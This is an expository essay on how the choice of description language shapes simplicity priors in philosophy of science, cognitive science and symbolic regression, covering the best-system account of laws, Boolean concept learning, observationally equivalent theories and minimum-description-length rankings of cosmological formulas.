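In 2009 Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed that no vocabulary is privileged and that each has its own best system, and therefore its own laws. "Everything is F" is a law relative to F, but physicists who care about mass, charge and spin can ignore it. The proposal also allows laws in biology or economics, whose terms would take far too long to define in the vocabulary of fundamental physics.

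Eddon and Meacham point out in *No Work for a Theory of Universals* that if one sentence is a law in the first language and another is a law in the second, neither is a law independently of a language. They prefer a version suggested by Barry Loewer and Carl Hoefer, which also considers how useful and explanatory a system is. "Everything is F" does very badly by that standard because nobody can extract a prediction from it. This version excludes F without appealing to natural properties, but it makes the laws depend partly on what people find useful.

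Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Demarest and Wilhelm (2026), in *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System*, list natural predicates and relative vocabularies among the current variants of the best system account. Urbaniak and Leuridan, in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that answering Lewis's problem requires neither.

If laws are relative to a vocabulary, it is hard to explain how scientists choose between theories with different vocabularies, as astronomers did when they abandoned Ptolemy's system for Copernicus's. Cohen and Callender reply that rival theories usually share some vocabulary, such as terms for observations, so scientists can compare how well each theory systematizes those observations. Wheeler finds this too vague, because each theory's supporters want to redescribe the sky in their own terms and may not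 care how well their theory does in someone else's.

### Charging for the translation

Wheeler proposes treating simplicity as compression, so the best theory is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. The invariance theorem might then seem to solve the problem, because its constant should be tiny compared with a record of the whole universe.

Wheeler explains that this isn't enough because a machine with F built in, like machine W, satisfies the theorem and still makes "everything is F" the best compression. The constant would be negligible for an infinite universe, but nobody knows whether ours is infinite, and an account of laws shouldn't rule out laws in finite universes.

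Wheeler therefore adds the length of the translation program to the length of the rival theory. Suppose that scientist A's theory takes 1,000 bits in A's language, and scientist B's theory takes 600 bits in B's. If a program that translates from B's language into A's takes 300 bits, A can reproduce the data with B's theory in 900 bits. B's theory is then shorter even by A's standard, so A should switch to it.

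If the translation takes 700 bits, B's theory takes 1,300 bits in A's language, so A keeps the original theory. B has no reason to switch either, because A's theory would take at least 1,000 bits in B's language unless that language has some shortcut for it. Wheeler accepts that near-ties will occur and suggests that scientists could settle them by asking which theory fits better with others they accept.

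Wheeler says that scientists can't write the program that translates F, so they can't assess the theory. A more direct answer is to count bits. A translation of F into ordinary terms has to include the content of S, so it is at least about as long as the shortest statement of S, which cancels the saving in length. But this argument works only for someone who starts with the ordinary vocabulary, because a scientist whose language already contained F wouldn't need a translation.

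### The cost of missing operators

Perfectly natural properties would fix a theory's predicates, but a theory also needs logical words such as "and" and "not". Eddon and Meacham note that one measure of simplicity might count "if … then" as more complex than "not", while another might not. Researchers can work out exactly how much such choices matter in a small enough logical language.

Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, start with four yes-or-no properties, such as being square or being red, which define 16 kinds of object. A category is any set of those kinds, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, categories. Formulas describe categories by combining properties with *Boolean operators*, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. Carcassi and Szymanik consider nine operators, including AND, OR, NOT, exclusive-or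 (XOR, true when exactly one input is true), NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and NOR (true when neither is). Different selections from the nine give 358 languages that can express every category but differ in the formula lengths they assign to categories.

*Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that a language with all nine operators can express every category in at most 8 symbols, while NAND alone needs up to 16, and OR with NOT up to 35. The 2022 study gives a higher maximum for NAND, 26. These counts appear to leave out the names of the properties, because 8 symbols would otherwise have room for only four names, too few for most categories.

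Two simple categories show how this affects a prior: objects that are both square and red, and objects that are square or red but not both. Each formula puts operators before their inputs, as in "AND square red". This notation needs no brackets, and no complete formula is the beginning of another, so the formulas form a prefix code. If all symbols are equally likely, the number of bits each one takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols in the language. A language with four operators and four properties has eight symbols, so each takes three bits. The table applies this calculation to shortest formulas from the 2022 study, now counting the property names.

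| Operators | Bits per symbol | Square and red | Square or red, not both | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 2.32 | 7 symbols, 16.3 bits | 11 symbols, 25.5 bits | 625 to 1 for "both" |
| NOT, AND, OR, NOR | 3 | 3 symbols, 9 bits | 7 symbols, 21 bits | 4,096 to 1 for "both" |
| NOT, OR, XOR | 2.81 | 6 symbols, 16.8 bits | 3 symbols, 8.4 bits | 343 to 1 for "not both" |

Moving from the second language to the third shifts the odds by 20.4 bits, a factor of about 1.4 million. None of the three languages is contrived the way F is.

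Data removes this shift quickly. A reliable report that a red circle belongs to the category rules out "square and red". If a learner thinks one label in twenty is wrong, each object that is square, red or both provides about 4.2 bits of evidence, so five of them cancel 20.4 bits. Sixteen reliable labels, one for each kind of object, identify any category whatever the language.

The shifts are larger for more complicated categories. At least one category needs 35 operators when the language has only OR and NOT, at 2.6 bits each, but at most eight with the full set, at 3.7 bits each. The operators alone take about 90 bits in the first language and 30 or less in the second, and adding the property names doesn't narrow the gap. Switching languages therefore changes the odds between this category and a simple one like "square" by at least 60 bits, or a factor of 10^18.

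Carcassi and Szymanik cite the invariance theorem to suggest that such differences become small for complex enough categories. But the theorem is about universal machines, on which a program can define a missing operator once and reuse it. In a plain Boolean formula, one has to write the operator out in full each time. For example, a formula with XOR can describe the objects that have an odd number of the listed properties by mentioning each property once. With only AND, OR and NOT, the shortest formula needs 4 mentions for two properties, 16 for four, and 64 for eight. This gap grows without bound as properties are added.

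### Inferring the language people think in

If people prefer simple concepts, the concepts they find easy might reveal which operators their minds treat as primitive. This idea is part of research on the *language of thought*, the hypothesis that people think by combining mental symbols according to rules, as in formal logic.

In an influential 2000 test, Jacob Feldman measured a concept's complexity by the length of its shortest formula in ordinary Boolean logic and compared this with how hard people found the concept to learn. Szymanik reports in *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought* that complexity accounted for 50% of the variation in the data. That is a strong relationship for a single measure, but Feldman chose the logical operators in advance.

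Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, explain how to test which logical primitives people think with. Without XOR as a primitive, "red or square, but not both" becomes "red and not square, or not red and square", which is much longer than "red or square". With XOR, the two concepts are equally long. So if people find "red or square, but not both" harder, that is evidence that XOR isn't a primitive in their language of thought. Grue is a puzzle because simplicity depends on the description language, and this test uses the same dependence to infer which language someone uses.

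Piantadosi and colleagues ran this test on a large scale. They recruited 1,596 people online and taught them 108 concepts, ranging from "circle" to "same shape as a blue object". Each participant had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five objects, which varied in shape, color and size, and guessed which were wudsy. They then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen, and moved on to the next of 25 sets. After a mistake, they had to wait five seconds. About 20 people completed each of two sequences of examples for every concept. On average they got 78% of the answers right, compared with 56% for guessing at the correct base rate.

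Piantadosi and colleagues modeled a learner with a given set of primitives to predict how people would respond to each object after the examples they had already seen. They then used people's actual responses to estimate how probable each primitive was and how fast memories faded. Finally, they compared how well different sets of primitives predicted the responses.

The language that fitted best had more operators than necessary. It included quantifiers over objects, such as "there is another object with the same shape", but not quantifiers over properties. A minimal language, such as one with only NAND, fitted worse even though it can express all the same Boolean concepts.

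Formula length can't explain why participants learned "circle and blue" faster than "circle or blue", because both have the same length in a language with AND and OR. The mind might give AND a higher probability, so that it takes fewer bits to encode. But Piantadosi and colleagues point out that a learner with no preference for AND could also find "circle and blue" easier, because fewer objects satisfy it and each positive example is therefore more informative. Separating these explanations requires a model of the whole learning process, and the conclusions about primitives depend on that model being roughly right. The participants were adults, so some of their primitives may be operations they had learned earlier in life.

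### Simulated learners

Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, asked whether such inferences could succeed even under ideal conditions. They simulated learners who used one of the 358 Boolean languages and had a simplicity prior based on that language. A simulated experimenter knew how the learners worked but not which language they used, and tried to identify it from their answers.

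Szymanik describes two designs. In the first, learners saw 1, 5, 10 or 15 examples of a category and judged whether the remaining objects belonged to it. The number of learners ranged from 1 to 250, and the simplicity bias had three strengths. Combining every option with every language gave 25,776 simulated experiments. In the second design, learners judged all 16 objects one at a time and found out the right answer after each. The experimenter stopped after 250 learners, or earlier if one language reached a probability of 95%. This design produced 1,432 experiments.

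Accounts of the results differ sharply. The 2023 paper's abstract states that the "vast majority" of Boolean languages can in principle be recovered accurately, though this depends crucially on the experimental design. Three years later, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik wrote that recovery succeeded in well under one percent of the simulated experiments, and that success required few operators, a strong simplicity bias and a favorable design.

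The two statements probably refer to different sets of experiments. Szymanik reports that most of the languages were recovered in the second design when the simplicity bias was strong. A majority of 358 languages is at least 180 successes, or about 13% of the experiments in that design, so a rate well under one percent can't apply to the second design but could apply to the first. Recovery is therefore possible with the right experiment, but an experimenter can't choose how strong people's simplicity bias is.

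A learner's description language is hard to recover from their answers because evidence removes the shift in the odds that the language produces. Once learners have seen enough labels to identify a category, they give the same answers whatever their language, so even a poor choice of language stops mattering. Only their earlier guesses carry information about the language, and a weak simplicity bias makes those guesses nearly the same in every language.

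In the simulations, languages with fewer operators were easier to recover. Piantadosi and colleagues concluded that people use a rich set of operators, which is harder to identify. Their conclusion could still be right, because they compared particular sets of primitives and used a wider range of concepts, including relations and quantifiers. But their evidence against a language with only NAND is probably stronger than their evidence for any exact list of human primitives, since many rich sets assign similar lengths to concepts. Real people are also less consistent than simulated learners, and Szymanik expects recovering their language to be much harder in practice.

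### Quantifiers and the order of a list

Iris van de Pol and colleagues (2023) applied a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity to quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "some", "all" and "most". Such a measure might seem to avoid the need to choose operators. Linguists have proposed that single words express only *monotone* quantifiers. "Most" is monotone because if most people in Seattle like hiking, then most of them like some outdoor activity. Replacing "hiking" with something more general keeps the sentence true. "At least six or at most two" isn't monotone.

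Van de Pol and colleagues first measured the length of each quantifier's shortest expression in a logical language, and monotone quantifiers tended to have shorter expressions. They then wrote quantifiers as strings of 0s and 1s and used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, to measure how well the strings compressed. Monotone quantifiers were again simpler, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that quantifiers with other properties that linguists consider universal were often more complex.

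They add that the way quantifiers are turned into strings can change which ones count as more complex. For example, suppose there are five marbles, and write 1 if a quantifier is true when a given number of them are red, and 0 if it is false. Listing the numbers from zero to five, "at least three" becomes 000111 and "an even number" becomes 101010. If the even numbers come first, in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, then "at least three" becomes 001011 and "an even number" becomes 111000. The 1s form a single block for "at least three" in the first order, but for "an even number" in the second.

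Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conclude that the invariance theorem only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to the way the mind encodes objects. They prefer to measure how easily neural networks learn a meaning, although networks also have biases. Counting upwards seems the obvious order for the marbles because of how people think of numbers. A psychologist who wants to predict what people find simple can test whether people do think this way, and would need to do so before using the compressed lengths as a prior.

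## Theories that predict the same observations

Experiments can show how people count, because different ways of counting lead to different behavior, but they can't distinguish between two theories that give every possible observation the same probability. Such theories are *observationally equivalent*, and physics has several well-known examples. Observations never change the relative probability of two such theories, so the simplicity prior alone determines it.

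### Odds that never change

The posterior log-odds of two theories are the difference between their description lengths plus the log-likelihood ratio. If the theories are observationally equivalent, P(D | T₁) equals P(D | T₂) for any data D, so the log-likelihood ratio is always zero. That leaves

log₂ [P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D)] = L(T₂) − L(T₁)

If theory 1 is 10 bits shorter than theory 2, the odds in its favor start at 1,024 to 1 and stay there however many observations follow. In another language, theory 2 might be 10 bits shorter. If these are the only two theories, users of the two languages will always be 99.9% sure of opposite conclusions. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) describes this as a limit on Bayesian convergence theorems, because the prior fixes how belief divides between such theories and no observations can change that division.

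The disagreement has no effect on predictions. Suppose theories 1 and 2 both give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, while theory 3 gives 20%. If their probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%, the averaged forecast is 60%. Swapping the probabilities of theories 1 and 2 leaves it at 60%. Solomonoff's sum likewise combines the weights of programs with the same output. The language can still affect the forecast by making theories 1 and 2 together less probable than theory 3, but data can correct that. The ranking of theories 1 and 2 against each other stays the same whatever the data, but it matters only to someone asking what produces the observations, as a user of the proposed Scientist AI might.

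### Idle parts and rewritings

In *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a theory in which the electromagnetic field tells tiny angels how to push charged particles instead of pushing the particles itself. The angels always obey, so no experiment can detect them. In most languages this theory is longer than ordinary electromagnetism, because it contains all of electromagnetism plus the angels.

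Even a contrived language can't easily reverse that ranking. Suppose the angels take about 60 bits to describe in an ordinary language, but a contrived language has a 10-bit codeword for the whole angel theory, like the codeword for the string s on machine W. On a universal machine, a program can start from that codeword and delete the angels. If the deletion takes 15 bits, ordinary electromagnetism takes at most 25 bits. The angel theory's description can therefore be at most 15 bits shorter than that of ordinary electromagnetism, however short its codeword, while in an ordinary language it is about 60 bits longer.

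In other pairs, each theory is a rewriting of the other, so neither has an idle part. Physicists in the 1920s developed quantum theory in two forms, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics. Norton notes that suitably rich formulations of the two can be converted into each other without loss. If the conversion takes 300 bits in either direction, either form could be up to 300 bits shorter, depending on the description language. There is no general reason to expect one of them in particular to be shorter.

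### Absolute velocity

Newton believed that the universe was at rest, but he realized that his theory would make the same predictions if the universe were moving at any constant velocity. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses this example, which van Fraassen made standard. All versions of the theory share Newton's laws and every relative position and motion, and they differ only in the velocity they assign to the universe.

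If the language has a short codeword for zero, "the velocity is zero" might take 2 bits, while a nonzero velocity with three components, each written to 20 binary digits, takes 60. Newton's version, which is at rest, is then 58 bits shorter, which gives it prior odds of about 3 × 10^17 to 1 over the moving version. But another language could express every velocity relative to a frame that moves at exactly that nonzero velocity. The moving version would then take 2 bits and Newton's version 60, although the predicted measurements would be the same.

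The obvious response is to drop the velocity and keep the laws. If dropping it means taking no position on it, probability theory supports this in every description language, because "Newton's laws and this velocity" can't be more probable than "Newton's laws" alone. But a theory that denies absolute velocity exists is a rival to all the versions that specify one, so this rule doesn't favor it. The argument for that theory is that the velocity, like the angels, adds nothing to the predictions.

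Kyle Stanford warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that there is no general guarantee of finding a formulation that keeps only what rival theories share.

### The ether and universal forces

Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity make the same predictions about how moving clocks slow and moving rods shrink. Lorentz attributed these effects to motion through the ether, a medium with one true state of rest. Einstein's theory has no such state. Norton describes getting from Lorentz's theory to Einstein's by accepting the readings of the slowed clocks and shortened rods as true times and lengths, and discarding the ether's state of rest.

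Special relativity is short in a language with a primitive for the *spacetime interval*, a measure of separation on which all observers agree. Lorentz's theory would be longer in that language because it would also have to specify a state of rest. In a language whose primitives are absolute length and absolute time, Lorentz's theory needs only the rules for how moving objects shrink and moving clocks slow, while special relativity has to construct the interval and then add that the absolute quantities have no physical meaning.

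Writing Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as programs may not separate them. A program that simulates moving clocks usually has to use the coordinates of some frame. A follower of Lorentz could take that frame to be the ether's, and a follower of Einstein could take it to be a convenience, without either changing the code. Long after 1905, Lorentz still insisted that the two theories were distinct. Most physicists decided that the ether's state of rest was superfluous, partly because any unaccelerated frame would work equally well and no observation favors one over another.

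Henri Poincaré and Hans Reichenbach described a similar case in geometry. Surveyors living on a sphere could measure it with rods. On a flat surface, a circle's circumference is 2π, or about 6.28, times its radius. But if the surveyors measured a path from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the sphere, they would find that the equator is only 4 times as long as that path.

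They can conclude that the surface is curved, or that it is flat and a universal force, which acts on all materials alike, stretches their rods. At the equator, this force would have to make rods pointing east-west 57% longer (a factor of π/2) and leave rods pointing north-south unchanged. Both accounts fit all the measurements, but the first assumes a curved surface, while the second assumes a flat surface and a force.

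If the description language has a primitive for "sphere", the curved account needs little more than a radius. If the primitives are flat distance and force, the flat account needs only the formula for the stretching, while the curved account has to define curved distance. It can do so with the same formula, so each account is nearly a rewriting of the other. Norton reports that nobody, including Reichenbach, thought the difference between them was physical. Reichenbach concluded that geometry is partly a matter of convention, while critics concluded that universal forces are artificial.

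Gravity is a less settled case. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs showed how to replace Newton's gravitational force with curvature of spacetime while keeping the same motions. The philosopher John Earman counts the two versions as rival theories. Norton thinks they are variants of one theory, because the force version only adds a background of unaccelerated motions that it doesn't need. In *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, Weatherall (2014) concludes that they are equivalent on at least one natural understanding of Newton's theory. So whether a simplicity prior has two theories to rank here depends on how Newton's theory is interpreted, which the equations alone don't determine.

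### Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its *wavefunction*, which usually contains several possible measurement results at once and changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. But a measurement gives a single result, with a probability given by the *Born rule*. The main interpretations use the same equation and, in all ordinary circumstances, give the same probabilities, but they disagree about what happens during a measurement.

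| Interpretation | What it adds to the equation | Primitive that would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | A rule that measurement reduces the wavefunction to one result at random | "Measurement" |
| Bohm's theory | A definite position for every particle at all times, and a law for how particles move | "Particle position" |
| Many-worlds | Nothing, according to its supporters; a rule for finding one observer's results, according to critics | "This observer's branch" |

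Hugh Everett proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wavefunction never collapses and every possible measurement result occurs, each in its own branch or "world". *The minimalism of many worlds* (Wallace, 2025) defends it as a view with no collapse and no probability at the fundamental level.

Both supporters and critics of the many-worlds interpretation appeal to Occam's razor. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) quotes the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who asks why anyone should invent so many worlds when other interpretations do without them. It also quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who lists the razor among the reasons to accept many-worlds. Zeilinger objects to how many things the theory says exist, whereas a simplicity prior measures something closer to the number of laws.

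*Decoherence is Simple* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that many-worlds is simpler than collapse interpretations because a program's length depends on its code, not on how many objects it simulates. Chemists don't need a separate law for each of the roughly 6 × 10^23 atoms in a gram of hydrogen. Similarly, the branches of many-worlds follow from the Schrödinger equation and add no bits, whereas the collapse rule is an additional law. Yudkowsky adds that people once used Occam's razor against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies, because it implied so many stars. If the collapse rule takes 100 bits, dropping it gives many-worlds odds of about 10^30 to 1, and no observation can change those odds as long as the interpretations make the same predictions.

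Critics reply that this compares the wrong programs. Under Solomonoff's prior, a program counts only if its output begins with the data an observer has seen. A program that simulates the wavefunction and prints every branch does not meet this condition, so it needs further instructions to pick out one observer's record.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why the instructions for finding our universe in a theory's output have to count toward the theory's length. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A very short program can print this string, but nobody can use it to predict anything without knowing where our universe's record is, and stating that position takes about as many bits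 as the record itself.

Hutter therefore adds the length of the observer's location to the length of the theory. In an ordinary universe the location is short. It takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. Hutter says the argument is separate from the puzzle of quantum measurement, so the critics are extending it when they apply it to branches.

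Suppose an observer measures 1,000 particles, each with two equally likely results. A program that prints the record by collapsing the wavefunction needs 1,000 bits to specify the random results, and a many-worlds program needs the same number to specify the branch. Which program is shorter therefore depends on whether the collapse rule is shorter than the rule that selects a branch.

The selection rule can't treat all branches alike. If one result has a 90% probability and occurs in 90 of 100 measurements, a rule that follows the Born probabilities encodes the results in about 47 bits. A rule that gives the two branches equal weight at every measurement needs 100 bits. A competitive selection rule must therefore contain the Born rule, just as the collapse rule does. Yudkowsky accepts that the origin of the Born probabilities is a fair question to raise about many-worlds.

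The selection program also has to stay in the branch it has chosen, or its later output could contradict its earlier output. The collapse program does this by deleting the other branches. Both programs need a way to recognize a measurement or a record. Most of the 100-bit saving could therefore disappear, and the remaining difference could favor either program, depending on how briefly the language can express "delete the rest" and "stay in this branch".

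A supporter of many-worlds can answer that a theory describes the world and that finding the observer is a separate task, so many-worlds keeps its saving in description length. But this answer applies the prior to descriptions of the world instead of programs that print observations. Someone has to choose what the codewords describe before choosing a language, and when the interpretations agree on every observation, data can't help with either choice.

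### Equivalences that broke down

*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* (Worrall, 2011) distinguishes theories that fit the same existing data from theories that share every observational consequence. Copernicus's Sun-centered astronomy at first predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, but the two were tied only on the data then available, and Kepler's refinements of Copernicus's system eventually outperformed Ptolemy's.

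Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that even a well-founded judgment that two theories predict the same observations can later stop holding, because scientists build new instruments and change the background assumptions they use to derive predictions. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists who identified absolute rest with the ether expected light to reveal the Earth's motion through it. That made absolute velocity look measurable, although experiments found no sign of the motion. Defenders of permanent equivalence reply that we should compare whole systems of belief, including the background assumptions. They add that their argument requires only that a theory have some equivalent rival at any given time, and that the rival can change.

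Bohm's theory isn't strictly equivalent to the collapse interpretation. David Bohm pointed out in 1952 that the parts of the wavefunction that never collapse could in principle have observable effects. He compared the chance of seeing such an effect to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze. Norton observes that people could have used the same comparison to dismiss any test between thermodynamics, which describes heat without mentioning atoms, and the kinetic theory, which explains heat as molecular motion. Such tests became feasible when physicists looked at other systems. For instance, the jittering of tiny grains suspended in water supported the kinetic theory.

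An experiment might also distinguish collapse from many-worlds. Deutsch (2016) describes versions of quantum theory in which measurements, and effectively nothing else, follow special random laws. Those laws make measurement irreversible, whereas the Schrödinger equation is reversible. An experimenter who could completely undo a measurement, including the observer's memory of it, could in principle tell which theory is right.

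Once the predictions differ at all, the permanent odds become ordinary prior odds, which enough data can overturn.

### What the remaining odds could mean

When two theories do keep making the same predictions, philosophers disagree about whether odds of 1,024 to 1 between them mean anything. The logical positivists treated theories with the same empirical predictions as equivalent, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, a prior should assign probability to the shared predictions and ignore any difference in length between the theories.

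That is hard to accept for some pairs. General relativity allows universes that have different overall shapes but look the same to any single observer, even one who lives forever. Space might wrap around on itself beyond the distance from which light can ever arrive, or it might not, and which of these is true looks like a question with an answer. Norton notes that the combined observations of all possible observers would decide the matter, although nobody could collect them in one place.

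Norton proposes that many observationally equivalent theories are one theory in two notations. A proof that two theories have the same observational consequences has to describe those consequences, which usually requires each theory's central terms. A proof short enough for a journal article therefore has to map one theory's structure closely onto the other's. If a part of one theory has no counterpart in the other, the predictions don't depend on it, and it is a strong candidate for being superfluous.

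For rewritings such as matrix and wave mechanics, this seems right. If one takes 500 bits to write and the other 510, the theory they both express has a length of 500 bits, and the 10-bit difference comes from the notation. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews several formal tests that philosophers have proposed for when two theories are equivalent. But Norton accepts that nothing forces anyone to call part of a theory superfluous. Lorentz's theory includes an absolute state of rest that Einstein's doesn't, and Lorentz could consistently go on believing in it.

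Norton also holds that observations can support one theory more than another even when both theories predict exactly the same observations. He argues that the fossil record supports an ancient Earth and not a world created in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place. Both theories give the fossils the same likelihood, so by Bayes's rule the difference in support has to come from the prior, and a simplicity prior can supply it. The only practical way to work out which fossils to expect is to go through the ancient history. The creation theory therefore has to include that history, and add that it didn't happen and when the world was created. Specifying the date takes about 13 bits if it could be any of the last 8,000 years. These additions make the creation theory longer in most languages, for the same reason that the angel theory is longer.

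Others go further and treat simplicity as evidence of truth even between theories that predict the same observations. Hutter calls program length a "quantitative objective way to decide" between theories whose predictions can't so far be told apart. His example compares string theory with the standard model of particle physics plus gravity. He guesses that a program for either would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest might take a tenth of that. But estimates of the translation constant for ordinary machines range from tens of bits to 100,000. Unless one theory's program is shorter by more than that constant, switching to another reasonable machine could reverse the result.

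Hutter justifies the razor by arguing that simpler theories are more likely to predict correctly. This does not help choose between theories that make the same predictions. The razor's past success does not help either, because nobody can check whether the simpler of two permanently equivalent theories was the true one. The closest evidence comes from theories that fit the same observations until new evidence distinguished them, and it is mixed. Kepler's success vindicated the simpler astronomy, but molecules turned out to exist even though thermodynamics could describe heat without them.

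The remaining position is that the choice is practical. Van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that its claims about observable things are all true. Someone who follows him can use whichever equivalent theory is shorter in their own language without believing its claims about unobservable things. Astronomers similarly switch between coordinates centered on the Earth and the Sun. Critics object that van Fraassen's reasons for caution would also count against believing a theory's predictions about the future. He replies that making full use of a theory requires believing at least those predictions.

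The philosopher W. V. O. Quine rejected the contrast between practical reasons and evidence. He thought that people revise their beliefs to make them simple, familiar and a good fit with experience, and that there is no further standard of evidence. But what counts as simple or familiar depends partly on the language people already use. So two communities with different languages could each have good evidence, by Quine's standard, for opposite claims about whether the ether exists.

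## Symbolic regression: how the set of operators decides which law is found

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a formula that someone has already chosen, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches over the formulas themselves, building them from a list of operators such as +, × and exp. This list acts as the description language. Computers can now score millions of formulas on the same data, so researchers can measure how much the list affects which formula is found.

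King traces the method to BACON, a program that Patrick Langley and colleagues described in 1987. It rediscovered known scientific laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant across measurements.

### Counting the nodes of a formula

A formula can be drawn as a tree, with each operator above its inputs. The tree for exp(x) + x has four nodes: +, exp, x and x. Most measures of a formula's complexity start from the number of nodes. As with Boolean formulas, listing the nodes from the top down gives a prefix code.

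Suppose the only symbols are +, ×, exp and x, so each takes 2 bits. Writing x⁴ as (x × x) × (x × x) takes seven nodes, or 14 bits. Adding an operator for squaring lengthens every symbol to 2.32 bits, but x⁴ can then be written as the square of the square of x, which takes three nodes, or about 7 bits.

| Symbols | x⁴ | exp(x) + x | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, ×, exp, x | 7 nodes, 14 bits | 4 nodes, 8 bits | 64 to 1 for exp(x) + x |
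| +, ×, exp, x, square | 3 nodes, 7.0 bits | 4 nodes, 9.3 bits | 5 to 1 for x⁴ |

The extra operator shifts the prior odds between the two formulas by 8.3 bits, a factor of 320. One accurate measurement at x = 1 would be enough to decide between them, because they give 1 and 3.72 there. But both give 6.55 at x = 1.6, so no number of measurements at that point would change the odds.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys argued in 1921 that simpler laws should start with higher probabilities. Jeffreys later proposed measuring the complexity of a law written as a differential equation by adding its order (the highest derivative), its degree (the power of that derivative) and the sizes of its coefficients. Motion at constant speed obeys y″ = 0, which scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A sine wave obeys y″ + y = 0, which scores 5. By this count, a sine wave is almost as simple as a straight line, but no finite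 formula built from +, × and x can express a sine wave.

### Four ways to score complexity

Most symbolic regression programs use a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines formulas and keeps those that fit well. The usual output is a *Pareto front*, a list of the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, from which someone has to pick one. Desmond (2025) argues in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that the usual ways of picking have no rigorous justification and can radically change the result.

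PySR, a widely used program by Miles Cranmer, counts each node in a formula as one unit of complexity by default, but users can give each operator its own weight. One of its selection rules scores each formula on the front by how much it reduces the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. If the next formula on the front differs only by an added sine, doubling the sine's weight halves that formula's score. More data may not correct a poor choice of weights, because the ranking by this score doesn't necessarily change as data accumulate, even if the true formula is on the front (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, 2023).

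An alternative is to measure fit and complexity in the same units. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022), the program generates every formula up to a maximum number of nodes and ranks them by minimum description length. The total length is

L = −ln(likelihood) + k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ + Σ [ln(|θᵢ|/Δᵢ) + ln 2]

Here k is the number of nodes and n is the number of different symbols in the formula. The cⱼ are whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, and the θᵢ are adjustable parameters. The program rounds each parameter to the nearest multiple of a step Δᵢ, and the ln 2 is the length needed to record its sign. A value of 0.84 recorded in steps of 0.02 is 42 steps from zero, so it takes log₂ 42 + 1, or 6.4 bits. The program chooses the step that best balances the length added by extra digits against the loss of fit from rounding. Natural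 logarithms give lengths in *nats*, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

Because n counts only the symbols a formula uses, adding an operator to the list never makes the other formulas longer. In the example above, making squaring available would shorten x⁴ from 7 bits to 3 and leave exp(x) + x at 6.3. Desmond mentions the tangent as another case. If tan is on the list, tan(x) has two nodes and two different symbols, or 2 bits. Without it, writing the same function as sin(x)/cos(x) takes five nodes and four different symbols, or 10 bits. The rule isn't quite a complete code, because a receiver would also have to be told which symbols the formula uses. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this omission in a footnote.

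A program can also learn its prior from existing formulas. The Bayesian machine scientist, which Roger Guimerà and colleagues published in 2020, gives each operator a probability based on how often it appears in a collection of equations. It treats the operators in a formula as independent, so sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) are equally probable. But physicists often add sines and rarely nest them. Bartlett and colleagues therefore adapted a simple language model, the *Katz back-off model*, in which an operator's probability also depends on the operators above it in the tree. If a combination doesn't appear in the collection, the model estimates its probability from shorter combinations, so unfamiliar formulas still get some probability.

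### The expansion of the universe

The 2022 study tested its method on the rate at which the universe expands. Astronomers measure this rate, H, at different redshifts. The redshift z says how much the expansion has stretched light on its way to us, so a higher redshift means an earlier time. With x = 1 + z, the Friedmann equation of standard cosmology is

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³

where the first term represents dark energy and the second represents matter. The operators were +, −, ×, ÷, powers and reciprocals. They produced 5.2 million formulas of up to ten nodes, which simplification reduced to 134,234 distinct ones.

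On 32 measurements from aging galaxies, the winner was H² = θ₀x², and the Friedmann equation came 39th, 10.3 bits behind. On 1,590 supernovae, the winner was θ₀xˣ, and the Friedmann equation came 37th, 7.1 bits behind, or odds of 136 to 1 against it. The Friedmann equation was long partly because the language had no symbol for the number 3, so x³ had to be written as x × x × x, and the equation took nine nodes. Allowing "x to the power 3" cuts it to seven nodes but moves it up only to 38th on the galaxy data and 34th on the supernovae, because the power operator and the number 3 also add bits.

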